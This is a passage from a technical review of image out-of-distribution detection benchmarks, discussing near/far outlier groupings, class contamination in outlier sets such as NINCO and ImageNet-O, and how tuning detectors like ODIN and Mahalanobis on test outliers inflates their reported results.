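The grouping isn't arbitrary, however. Vaze and colleagues chose the Hard classes by meaning, before OpenOOD used them, and they turned out to be hard for detectors too. Most detectors have a higher AUROC on the far group than on the near group, so the grouping captures a difference that many of them share. It could still fail on a detector that wasn't used to make it. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K with the same outlier datasets, the detector RankFeat had an AUROC of 57% on the near group and 38% on the far group.

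A bigger danger is choosing outliers because a single detector missed them. ImageNet-O contains images that the softmax score of one ResNet-50 failed to flag. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv tested 525 classifiers on it in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), and the ResNet-50 used to select the images came last. Its rank reflects how the test was built more than how well ResNet-50 detects outliers. OpenOOD sorts whole datasets instead of picking individual images, which should make this bias much smaller.

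Near and far labels based on performance or style can also change between versions of a benchmark. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues listed only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD, which left iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD. Version 1.5 of their benchmark puts both in the far group, so near-OOD results for ImageNet cover different images in the two versions.

### When the far outliers are harder

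Zhang and colleagues treat "near" and "far" as equivalent to "hard" and "easy". Their CIFAR results allow a fair test of this because they sorted those outliers by content. The table gives AUROCs for five detectors. RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that corrects for how unusual an image is overall. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that does not fit the pattern of the training data.

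| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.03% | 90.73% | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 80.91% | 79.77% |
| RMDS | 89.80% | 92.20% | 80.15% | 82.92% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 93.48% | 74.98% | 81.70% |
| Gram matrices | 58.66% | 71.73% | 51.66% | 73.36% |

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, all five detectors did better on far outliers than on near ones. With CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline did 2.5 points worse on the far group than on the near group. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.1 points for near and 0.4 for far, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Energy showed a smaller reversal. The three detectors that use the network's features directly still did better on the far group.

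This may be because a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog resembles several of CIFAR-100's animals, so the classifier splits its probability among them and the softmax score flags the image. A texture or a digit resembles none of the classes, but one logit may still be well above the rest. Lee and Kang's results fit this explanation, since the softmax baseline detected MNIST less reliably than CIFAR-10 on two CIFAR-100 networks. Features can still show that such an image is unusual when the softmax probabilities do not.

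The grouping also affects which detector looks best. On CIFAR-100, ViM was 5 points behind the softmax baseline on near outliers and 4 points ahead on far ones. It would look like a clear improvement if tested only on far outliers such as digits, textures and scenes.

### Grading outliers for each model

Galil and colleagues gave up on a single division into near and far. They grade the classes of ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet database, separately for each combination of classifier and score. First they remove every class that overlaps with ImageNet-1K. This excludes "bear", for example, because ImageNet-1K has brown bears, and "pool table", because pictures of pool balls often include one. The grading then works as follows:

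1. Take 200 images from each remaining class, and use 150 of them to compute the classifier's average confidence. A higher average means that the class is harder to detect.
2. Sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
3. Choose 11 groups at evenly spaced percentiles, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).
4. Measure the AUROC of each group against ImageNet's validation images, using the 50 images per class that played no part in the grading.

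Galil and colleagues did this for 525 classifiers with the softmax score. The AUROC fell at each higher level, as the method largely guarantees, and was close to chance at level 10. The differences between models are more informative than this decline. One large vision transformer had the highest AUROC at all 11 levels. More accurate classifiers also tended to be better detectors, in line with Vaze and colleagues' result. Some alternatives to the softmax score improved detection at some levels and worsened it at others, which a single average would hide.

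Whether the hardest classes should count as outliers depends on the user. The viceroy butterfly closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet-1K class, and each of the 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. An entomologist would want a detector to flag viceroys, but many other users wouldn't care. The software lets users leave such classes out.

Individual grading is worthwhile only if the hard classes differ from model to model. In *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), which uses the same grading, no class below level 10 appeared at the same level for every model, and every class appeared at every level for at least one model. With hundreds of models, though, a few unusual ones could produce both results even if the levels were nearly the same for most of the others.

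Zhang and colleagues have two objections to this method as a general benchmark. One is that running each classifier on nearly all of ImageNet-21K takes a lot of compute. Galil and colleagues have published the gradings for their 525 models, but only for the softmax score. A researcher could save the features and logits from one run and reuse them for many post-hoc detectors, so most of the compute would go to running new classifiers.

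Their more serious objection is that two detectors are graded on different images. The easiest group for the softmax score would not contain the same classes as the easiest group for ASH, so comparing their AUROCs at level 0 is ambiguous. Galil and colleagues maintain that the comparison is fair because a level means the same thing for every model, with level 5 always the median difficulty. That works for measuring how quickly a detector gets worse as its outliers get harder, but it does not show which detector to use for a particular kind of outlier. Suppose one detector misses insects and catches tools, while another does the reverse. Their curves could be identical, so someone setting up a camera to monitor insects would need to test both on the same insects to choose between them.

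## How many test outliers actually show known classes?

The standard test counts every image from the outlier dataset as OOD, but researchers usually check the dataset's list of classes rather than every image. As a result, some supposed outliers show a class the classifier was trained on, a problem called contamination. A good detector accepts these images, and the test counts each acceptance as an error.

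*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) distinguishes two ways known classes can appear among test outliers. In categorical contamination, the outlier class itself overlaps with a known one, as when the scene category "hayfield" serves as an outlier for a classifier that has a class for hay. In incidental contamination, the outlier class is new but an image also contains a known object, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. Comparing class lists can catch categorical contamination but not incidental contamination.

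### The arithmetic

Let c be the share of the outliers that are really ID. A perfect detector gives every true outlier a higher score than every ID image. If the contaminated images score like ordinary ID images, each of them has an even chance of outscoring a random ID image, so

AUROC = (1 − c) · 1 + c · ½ = 1 − c/2

If a fraction c of the test outliers show known classes, a detector whose true AUROC is A gets (1 − c)·A + c/2. When c is 20%, even a perfect detector gets only 90%. Detectors with true AUROCs of 95% and 90% get 86% and 82%, so the gap between them shrinks from five points to four.

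The effect on FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive. With ID as positive, the threshold accepts 95% of ID images and therefore also 95% of the contaminated ones, so a perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0.95c, or 19% in this example. With OOD as positive, the detector must flag 95% of the supposed outliers. Only 80% of these are true outliers, so even a perfect detector must also flag three quarters of the contaminated images. The threshold that does this also flags three quarters of all ID images, which gives an FPR95 of 75%.

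### Inspecting the ImageNet outlier sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if any object from the 1,000 classes was visible, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. The last column applies the formula above to their figures.

| Outlier set | Images showing a known class | AUROC of a perfect detector |
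|---|---|---|
| Places (50 scene categories) | 59.5% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | 53.4% | 73.3% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 41.6% | 79.2% |
| Galil and colleagues' test set | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 84.0% |
| 360 older ImageNet classes | 26.9% | 86.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% |
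| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% |

With 400 images, the larger shares are uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, which doesn't change the picture.

Several of these sets had already had some filtering. The Places subset was limited to 50 categories supposedly absent from ImageNet-1K, but these include cornfields (corn is a class) and underwater scenes, which mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers (also classes). For Textures, earlier researchers had removed four overlapping patterns, such as "honeycombed", but 20% of the remaining images still showed known classes, partly because many of the striped things pictured were zebras.

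Sets taken from the full ImageNet database have a further problem, because its classes overlap in ways its hierarchy doesn't record. The hierarchy lists neither "police dog" nor "German shepherd" as a kind of the other, but most of the "police dog" pictures show German shepherds. Galil and colleagues' filtering missed the class "orange", which is also in ImageNet-1K. Such classes probably ended up at the hardest levels of the grading, because classifiers tend to be confident about them.

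### Better classifiers can look worse

Contamination matters more because it lowers some detectors' results more than others. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat that ImageNet-1K lacks, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image as in-distribution, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the image as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it flagged the image as an outlier, which counted as a success.

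Whether a detector should accept this picture is debatable, since its main subject is an animal outside the known classes. A definition based on the main subject alone would give lower contamination rates than those in the table. But the picture is a poor test under either definition, because a classifier that predicts "orange" correctly identifies an object in it.

Removing the contaminated images from the 400 taken from Species lowered one vision transformer's FPR95 (ID positive) by 25.6 points with the softmax score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector. On the 400 from Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The old test had therefore understated the Mahalanobis detector's performance on this network. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the apparent errors were images that contained a known object.

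### How NINCO was built

The replacement set is NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 came from Species. The others came from collections of food, scenes and household objects, or from new searches of iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites.

Bitterwolf and colleagues first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and biological taxonomy, and rejected it if it fitted any keyword of an ImageNet class. They rejected Sumatran orangutans because one ImageNet class has the keyword "orangutan", even though the Latin name listed beside it refers only to the Bornean species. They then examined every image themselves, with a vision transformer's top five ImageNet predictions displayed to remind them what to look for. They removed images that showed even part of an object from an ImageNet class, ambiguous images, and images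 that didn't show the intended outlier, such as photographs of animal tracks.

The 64 classes were chosen to be varied and difficult, not sampled at random, so the paper recommends reporting results for each class as well as the mean. Results differ greatly between classes. The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector accepted no sweet peas, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it often classified as bagels.

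The table gives the mean FPR95 over the 64 classes, with in-distribution (ID) images as the positive class. The first two networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 51.9% | 47.2% | 72.4% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 43.3% | 77.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 62.7% | 51.8% | 77.9% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 41.5% | 78.6% |
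| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 49.6% | 85.9% |
| RMDS | 31.2% | 42.4% | 69.5% |

On the vision transformer, ViM was the best method on the older sets, but Mahalanobis was best on NINCO, where RMDS rose from sixth place to second. Among networks using the softmax score, transformers pretrained on captioned images led on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt overtook them on NINCO. These changes can't all be due to contamination, because NINCO also contains different kinds of outlier. The before-and-after comparison on Species and Places is better evidence of contamination's effect, since only the contaminated images changed.

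Deciding what an image shows is hard even for people who know the classes well. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched for outliers in ImageNet's validation set, starting with 2,597 images to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned none of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image separately, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 outliers, found a known class in 962 images and could not decide on 980. Even among the 474 images that the earlier project had explicitly marked as showing no ImageNet class, 42% did show one.

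Mislabelled images on the ID side lower the AUROC much less. The 655 confirmed outliers are 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images, which by the same arithmetic would lower a perfect detector's AUROC by about 0.7 points. As a test set, these outliers are much harder than NINCO. On one large transformer, the lowest FPR95 (ID positive) among 21 detectors was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. This is partly because the outliers were found among images that human checkers had already accepted as belonging to an ImageNet class.

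### Unit tests

Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues released 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 synthetic images that any good detector should flag. Some images are plain black, white, grey or coloured, and others contain stripes, blobs, shuffled pixels or noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. They suggest reporting the number of failures separately, because an average could hide a serious weakness on plain black images.

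Many detectors failed tests, including some that did well on photographs. ViM, Mahalanobis and RMDS each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image. The softmax baseline flagged all of these images but accepted 60.5% of images with horizontal stripes. But Mahalanobis passed every test on the vision transformer that did best on NINCO.

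Users can change the suggested 10% limit, and a count of failures at that limit doesn't distinguish a detector that accepts 11% of the images from one that accepts them all. Passing is also weak evidence that a detector will work on photographs. The tests are most useful for ruling out detectors with an obvious defect.

### Re-sorting the CIFAR outliers

The CIFAR benchmarks had a similar problem. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that about 15% of Tiny ImageNet's test images show one of CIFAR-10's classes. These images include three breeds of cat and six of dog, so if a test treats the whole dataset as OOD, a detector has to accept dogs from CIFAR-10 but reject dogs from Tiny ImageNet to score well.

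With 15% contamination, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 92.5%. But ODIN, the energy score and MCD (which trains on extra outliers) had AUROCs of 99.8%, 99.5% and 99.9%. They could score this high only if they also flagged most of the cats and dogs from Tiny ImageNet. They must have been responding to something other than the class, such as the traces of resizing that Tack and colleagues found.

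Yang and colleagues moved the overlapping classes to the ID side of the test and searched the other classes by hand for stray known objects. On the re-sorted benchmark, the three AUROCs fell to 88.8%, 90.4% and 88.9%. Relabelling alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Suppose a detector separates the two datasets perfectly, and 1,500 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 images then move to the ID side. The detector still separates the 10,000 CIFAR images from the remaining outliers, but not the 1,500 moved images, so the AUROC should be about 93.5%. The new benchmark also removed resizing artifacts, as Anirudh and Thiagarajan note, which may account for the rest.

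For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues used this sorting but deleted the overlapping images, 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, instead of moving them. Deletion is simpler, but it removes the images that would show whether a detector rejects a photograph of a dog just because it comes from another dataset.

Their ImageNet benchmark is more contaminated because it uses Textures and the Hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark alongside NINCO. A perfect detector would average only about 90% over the two near-OOD sets, NINCO and the Hard set, if it scored the Hard set's contaminated images like ID images.

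Not all recent papers acknowledge the problem. *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes both kinds of contamination and names NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as remedies. But *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) still presents a set of 50 outlier categories as absent from ImageNet-1K, and *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) calls its subsets of Places and Textures "de-duplicated". *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses NINCO with the Hard set and Textures, as OpenOOD does.

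### Outliers chosen to fool one model

Besides being contaminated, ImageNet-O has a different bias. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They took images from the full ImageNet database, removed those from ImageNet-1K, and kept the ones to which a ResNet-50 gave a high softmax probability. They then picked 2,000 clear images by hand. The ID images are validation images from 200 ImageNet classes.

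A ResNet-50 using the softmax score had an AUPR (OOD positive) of 16.2%, slightly below the 16.7% chance level, as expected, since the images were selected against it.

The images were also hard for networks other than the ResNet-50 used to select them. AUPR was 15.2% for the smaller ResNet-18, 18.0% for the larger ResNet-152, and 24.8% for the best vision transformer. So the set captures weaknesses that many networks share, as well as ResNet-50's own.

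The bias extends to similar scores. If it affected only the softmax score, the largest logit should have done better, but Hendrycks and colleagues found it slightly worse across more than ten networks. The two scores are usually high for the same images. A detector based on feature distances may match them less often, and could beat the softmax score on ImageNet-O partly because nobody chose the images to make it fail.

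Selecting images for high confidence also tends to increase contamination, since high confidence is appropriate when an image contains a known object. The graduate students who checked the images had memorised the classes, but a fifth of the images in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sample still showed a known class.

### When the "outlier" class was in the training data

A more serious mistake is to train on a class and then use it as the outlier. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this in a test on scanned documents that used memos as the outlier class. The network had trained on memos, and the detector, which measures an input's distance from the training data, had memos among its reference examples. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, because memos were closer to the bulk of the training data than the ID test documents were.

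Balachandran then retrained the network without memos, and the AUROC rose to 0.911. The retraining experiments covered 20 document models and 15 text models, and the class left out varied between runs. The original failure and its correction therefore concern documents and text, not photographs.

The paper also proposes a way to spot such a leak without retraining the network. If the network was trained on the class of the supposed outliers, a simple classifier given labels for which examples are outliers can separate them almost perfectly, while detectors without those labels do poorly. In a controlled test with CIFAR images, checking for this pattern identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a pair that is hard to separate even without a leak.

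An audit of 24 combinations of network and outlier dataset, drawn from the standard image benchmarks, flagged only that case, and Balachandran concludes that the usual dataset pairs don't have this kind of leak. Their outliers can still show known classes. For example, the audit includes STL-10 as an outlier dataset for CIFAR-10, although the two share nine of their ten classes. The method didn't flag this pair because it looks for outlier classes among the detector's reference examples, which didn't include STL-10's images of airplanes, cats and dogs.

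## What happens when detectors are tuned on the test outliers?

Many detectors have settings that researchers must choose. For ODIN (2017) and the Mahalanobis detector (2018), the two best-known early rivals of the softmax baseline, researchers chose the settings using samples from the same outlier datasets they tested on. They excluded the tuning images from the test, so a detector could not do well by memorising them. But a detector tuned on images of house numbers may do well on other images of house numbers without being any better at catching unexpected outliers.

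### How ODIN works

Liang and colleagues built ODIN on top of an ordinary trained classifier. It scores an image in three steps:

1. Divide every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax.
2. Change the image very slightly, in whatever direction raises its top softmax probability.
3. Run the changed image through the network again, and flag it if the top probability is at or below a threshold.

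With a temperature, the softmax becomes

p_i(x; T) = exp(f_i/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j/T)

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax. At T = 1000 all the probabilities are nearly equal, but their small differences can rank images better. Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives logits of (10, 7, 0) for a photograph of a dog and (4, 0, 0) for an outlier. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.953 for the dog and 0.965 for the outlier, so the outlier scores higher. At T = 1000 they are 0.3348 and 0.3342, so the dog scores higher.

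The ordinary softmax lowers the dog's score because the logit for one other class, cat, is fairly close to the top logit. At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6.5 for the dog and 4 for the outlier. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have logits like the dog's, with some close to the top one and others far below it.

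The change to the image in step 2 is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(x; T))

where p_max is the top probability and the gradient ∇_x shows how it responds to each colour value in the image. Every value moves up or down by the same small amount ε. An adversarial attack uses the same calculation to lower the probability of the correct class, but ODIN uses it to raise the probability of the predicted one. The probability usually rises more for ID images, because their gradients tend to be larger, and this widens the gap between the two groups.

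Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each outlier dataset. They set aside 1,000 of its images and tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 (ID positive) on those images and tested it on the rest. In their headline result, FPR95 on crops from Tiny ImageNet fell from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%, using a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, as the CIFAR-10 classifier.

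### Does the choice of tuning outliers matter?

A deployed detector uses the same temperature and perturbation size for every kind of outlier it encounters. Liang and colleagues recognised this problem and wrote that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". In an appendix, they tuned ODIN on each of seven outlier datasets and tested each version on all seven, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset.

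On the DenseNet, the choice of tuning set made no difference for most combinations, except when it was cropped LSUN. Tuning on cropped LSUN instead of resized Tiny ImageNet raised the share of resized Tiny ImageNet images that ODIN accepted from 7.5% to 14.9%, and the share of iSUN images from 6.3% to 12.6%. The baseline accepted 40.7% and 37.2%, so the claim holds if it means only that ODIN kept a clear lead on this network.

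ODIN's lead over the baseline was less robust on a Wide ResNet. The baseline accepted 35.0% of the LSUN crops. ODIN accepted 21.8% when tuned on other LSUN crops but 31.3% when tuned on resized Tiny ImageNet, so most of its advantage on LSUN crops depended on having samples from that dataset for tuning.

The experiment was also an easy test of the claim. On the DenseNet, six of the seven datasets had the same best settings, T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014, so transferring settings among those six could not change the results. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the best ε ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, and the best temperature was 1000 for photographs but 1 for random noise. Liang and colleagues did not repeat the transfer experiment with CIFAR-100.

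Near outliers needed different settings again. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as outliers, the best settings were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is almost the plain softmax baseline. ODIN then accepted 81.1% of the outliers, compared with 84.1% for the baseline.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes. It models each class as a Gaussian cloud in feature space. The clouds have different centres μ_c, which are the average features of the training images in each class, but share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest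 centre:

S(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where z is the image's feature vector. The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in a direction where training images vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a class, being 2 units from the centre adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 16 in the second.

Nothing so far requires any outliers. But the full detector also perturbs the image, as ODIN does, and combines distances from several layers of the network:

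S(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · S_ℓ(x)

where S_ℓ is the distance at layer ℓ and α_ℓ is its weight. To set the weights, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 images each from the ID dataset and the outlier dataset of the coming test, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart. The detector is thus partly a small classifier for one particular outlier dataset.

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the distance at the last layer alone detected 54.5% of the SVHN images. Perturbing the images raised this to 92.3%, and also combining the layers raised it to 96.4%. Some of the improvement must come from the extra information in the earlier layers, so the total improvement does not measure the effect of tuning alone.

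Lee and colleagues provide a better check. They also tuned the detectors on ID images and adversarial copies of them, since developers may have no sample of the outliers. They made the copies with the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack. The table gives the share of outliers the detectors caught on their ResNets, again with 95% of ID images accepted. "Outliers" and "adversarial" refer to the images used for tuning.

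| ID dataset | Test outliers | Softmax baseline | ODIN, outliers | ODIN, adversarial | Mahalanobis, outliers | Mahalanobis, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 44.7% | 72.5% | 69.6% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
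| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 20.4% | 49.2% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and SVHN as the outliers, ODIN fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the baseline, when it was tuned on adversarial images instead of the test outliers. This strongly suggests that the tuning data matter, although adversarial images are a more drastic substitute than another set of photographs.

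The Mahalanobis detector beat the baseline in every row. Lee and colleagues say that it maintains its performance without outliers, which is fair for Tiny ImageNet and LSUN on the CIFAR-10 network but not for the CIFAR-100 rows. They also say that it beats ODIN even when only ODIN has access to outliers. This is true in most of their tests, but not for SVHN on either ResNet in the table.

In the published NIPS 2018 peer reviews, one reviewer objected to the main experiments by Lee and colleagues. The reviewer wrote that the whole evaluation should assume that nobody knows what the outliers look like, because otherwise it is a "toy problem" of telling two classes apart. The reviewer acknowledged that earlier papers had evaluated detectors the same way and asked Lee and colleagues to give the adversarial results more prominence.

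### Testing on a third dataset

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) proposed a test called OD-test that uses three datasets. Researchers train the classifier on the ID dataset, fit the detector and its threshold using one outlier dataset, and measure accuracy on a different outlier dataset. For example, they might train on CIFAR-10, choose the threshold using MNIST, and test on Tiny ImageNet. They repeat this for every suitable combination and average the results.

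Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets, ranging from MNIST digits to 96×96-pixel photographs, and two kinds of random noise. This gave 308 combinations of three datasets for each method, compared with 46 pairs for the conventional test. They ran more than 10,000 experiments. They gave the ID images and outliers equal weight, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

The clearest result came from an ordinary network trained to separate the ID images from one outlier dataset. Its accuracy was nearly perfect in the conventional two-dataset test but averaged 68% on a third dataset. The conventional test would have ranked it as an excellent outlier detector, even though it had mostly learned to recognise the outliers it was trained on.

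Other methods also did worse on the third dataset, and those with more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers tended to decline the most. ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold, was the best method on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. The Mahalanobis detector was not tested.

Some of the drop may come from the threshold alone. OD-test reports accuracy at a threshold chosen on one outlier dataset, and a detector could rank the images in a third dataset well but still have a badly placed threshold. That error would not affect AUROC. The accuracy figures are closer to what a user would experience, but they can't be compared directly with the AUROCs in other papers.

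### Tuning without outliers

One response is to choose every setting from ID data. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) does this by changing the classifier's last layer so that each logit is a ratio:

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

The network learns both parts during ordinary training. The divisor g(x) replaces the temperature and can vary from image to image, so there is no temperature to tune. For the perturbation, the method picks the size that gives ID validation images the most familiar scores on average. This requires no outliers, but it doesn't check whether the same perturbation makes outliers look just as familiar. Unlike ODIN, the method can't be added to an already trained classifier, because the network needs the new last layer from the start of training.

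Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, avoid using outliers in another way. For each class, their Gram-matrix detector records the lowest and highest values of each feature correlation across the training images. At test time, the score adds up how far an image's correlations fall outside the ranges for its predicted class. They chose this design because they found that the fitted parts of detectors such as Mahalanobis did not transfer to other outliers or networks, so each combination of ID dataset, outlier dataset and network needed its own detector.

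By their count, the Gram-matrix detector did at least as well as the tuned detectors in 21 of 24 comparisons, without learning from any outliers. However, most of those comparisons used resized LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and iSUN, and the detector's lead on LSUN disappeared when Anirudh and Thiagarajan resized the photographs without the artifacts. Tuning without outliers removes one source of error but does not correct the faults in the test images.

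### ODIN and Mahalanobis in a later benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 chooses detector settings on a separate set of validation outliers instead of on samples from each test dataset. In its near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 88.03%, ODIN had 82.87%, and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector had 60.43%. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector had both easily beaten the baseline in their original papers.

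It would be a mistake to attribute the whole reversal to tuning, because several other things changed too:

- The outliers are nearer. OpenOOD's near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while the original tests relied on house numbers, scenes and noise as well as Tiny ImageNet.
- Zhang and colleagues removed the Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR-10's classes and avoided the old resized files.
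- The classifiers are different networks with different training, and both detectors are sensitive to this.

Liang and colleagues' own results suggest that ODIN lost much of its lead because the outliers resembled the training data. When they tested a CIFAR-10 network against CIFAR-100, ODIN raised the AUROC only from 89.0% to 89.8%. That similarity doesn't explain why ODIN scored five points below the baseline in OpenOOD. A plausible reason is that its settings suited one kind of outlier and harmed detection of another, given that ODIN's best settings for held-out CIFAR-100 classes barely changed the baseline method.

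The early layers are a likely cause of the problem for the Mahalanobis detector. Lee and colleagues found that these layers often separated LSUN and Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-10 better than the final layer did. Fitting the detector on badly resized images could therefore have given the early layers a large weight because they detect aliasing. They would be much less useful for detecting cleanly resized photographs of unfamiliar objects.

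### How much of a fitted gain is dataset recognition?

Lee and Kang measured the effect of tuning while holding everything else constant. They split the ID validation images into halves A and B, and split each outlier dataset in the same way. They then fitted each detector twice:

- In the within-dataset protocol, the detector is fitted on half A and one half of an outlier dataset, and tested on half B and the other half of that same dataset.
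- In the held-out protocol, the detector is fitted on half A and samples from all the *other* outlier datasets, and tested on exactly the same images as before.

They define inflation as the difference between the two AUROCs, averaged over outlier datasets. They measured it on 11 public ImageNet networks using five outlier datasets, and on six architectures, each trained three times on CIFAR-100, using six outlier datasets.

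They also needed a reference score with nothing to tune. Their choice, VarRatio, uses an image's Mahalanobis distances d_c to all the classes:

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x)

A typical ID image is close to one class and at widely varying distances from the others, so the first term is small and the second is large. The table compares VarRatio with detectors that have more and more freedom to fit the outliers. The 13 summary scores include the distance to the nearest class and the energy.

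| What is fitted | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Neural network on the same 13 scores | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| Linear fit on all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

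Under the within-dataset protocol, the linear fit on all features beat VarRatio by 9.8 points on ImageNet, but its lead fell to 2.5 points on a new test dataset. On CIFAR-100, it led by 13.7 points under the within-dataset protocol but trailed VarRatio by 6.1 points on a new dataset. A researcher using the within-dataset protocol would therefore have chosen the fitted detector for CIFAR-100, although users would have been better off without fitting.

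The error rates at a fixed threshold are worse. With 95% of ID images accepted, the linear fit on all features also accepted 5.0% of ImageNet outliers in the within-dataset protocol and 35.3% in the held-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 26.2% and 79.8%.

#### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

Overfitting usually means that a model with too many parameters memorises its training examples. Both protocols rule out memorisation by testing on new images. Lee and Kang also varied the size of the neural network that reads the 13 summary scores. Increasing it from 13 parameters to about 540,000 raised the inflation on ImageNet only from 1.9 to 3.6 points and barely changed the held-out AUROC.

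The detector's input mattered much more. In one experiment, Lee and Kang used an image's distances to all the classes as input to a linear fit, either in a fixed class order or sorted from nearest to farthest. Both lists contain the same numbers, but sorting hides which distance belongs to which class. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted list. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8. The fixed order gave more inflation on all 17 networks.

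Outliers from a collection of plant photographs might mostly be close to ImageNet's few flower classes. A detector that can tell which classes are nearby can learn to flag images near the flower classes. This works very well on other plants but is useless for household objects. If the distances are sorted, the detector can't tell which classes they belong to, so it can learn only general patterns, such as that outliers tend to be far from every class.

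For linear fits, Lee and Kang derived a formula for the separation that is lost when the outlier dataset is new:

lost separation = ‖Δ_t‖ · (1 − cos θ_t)

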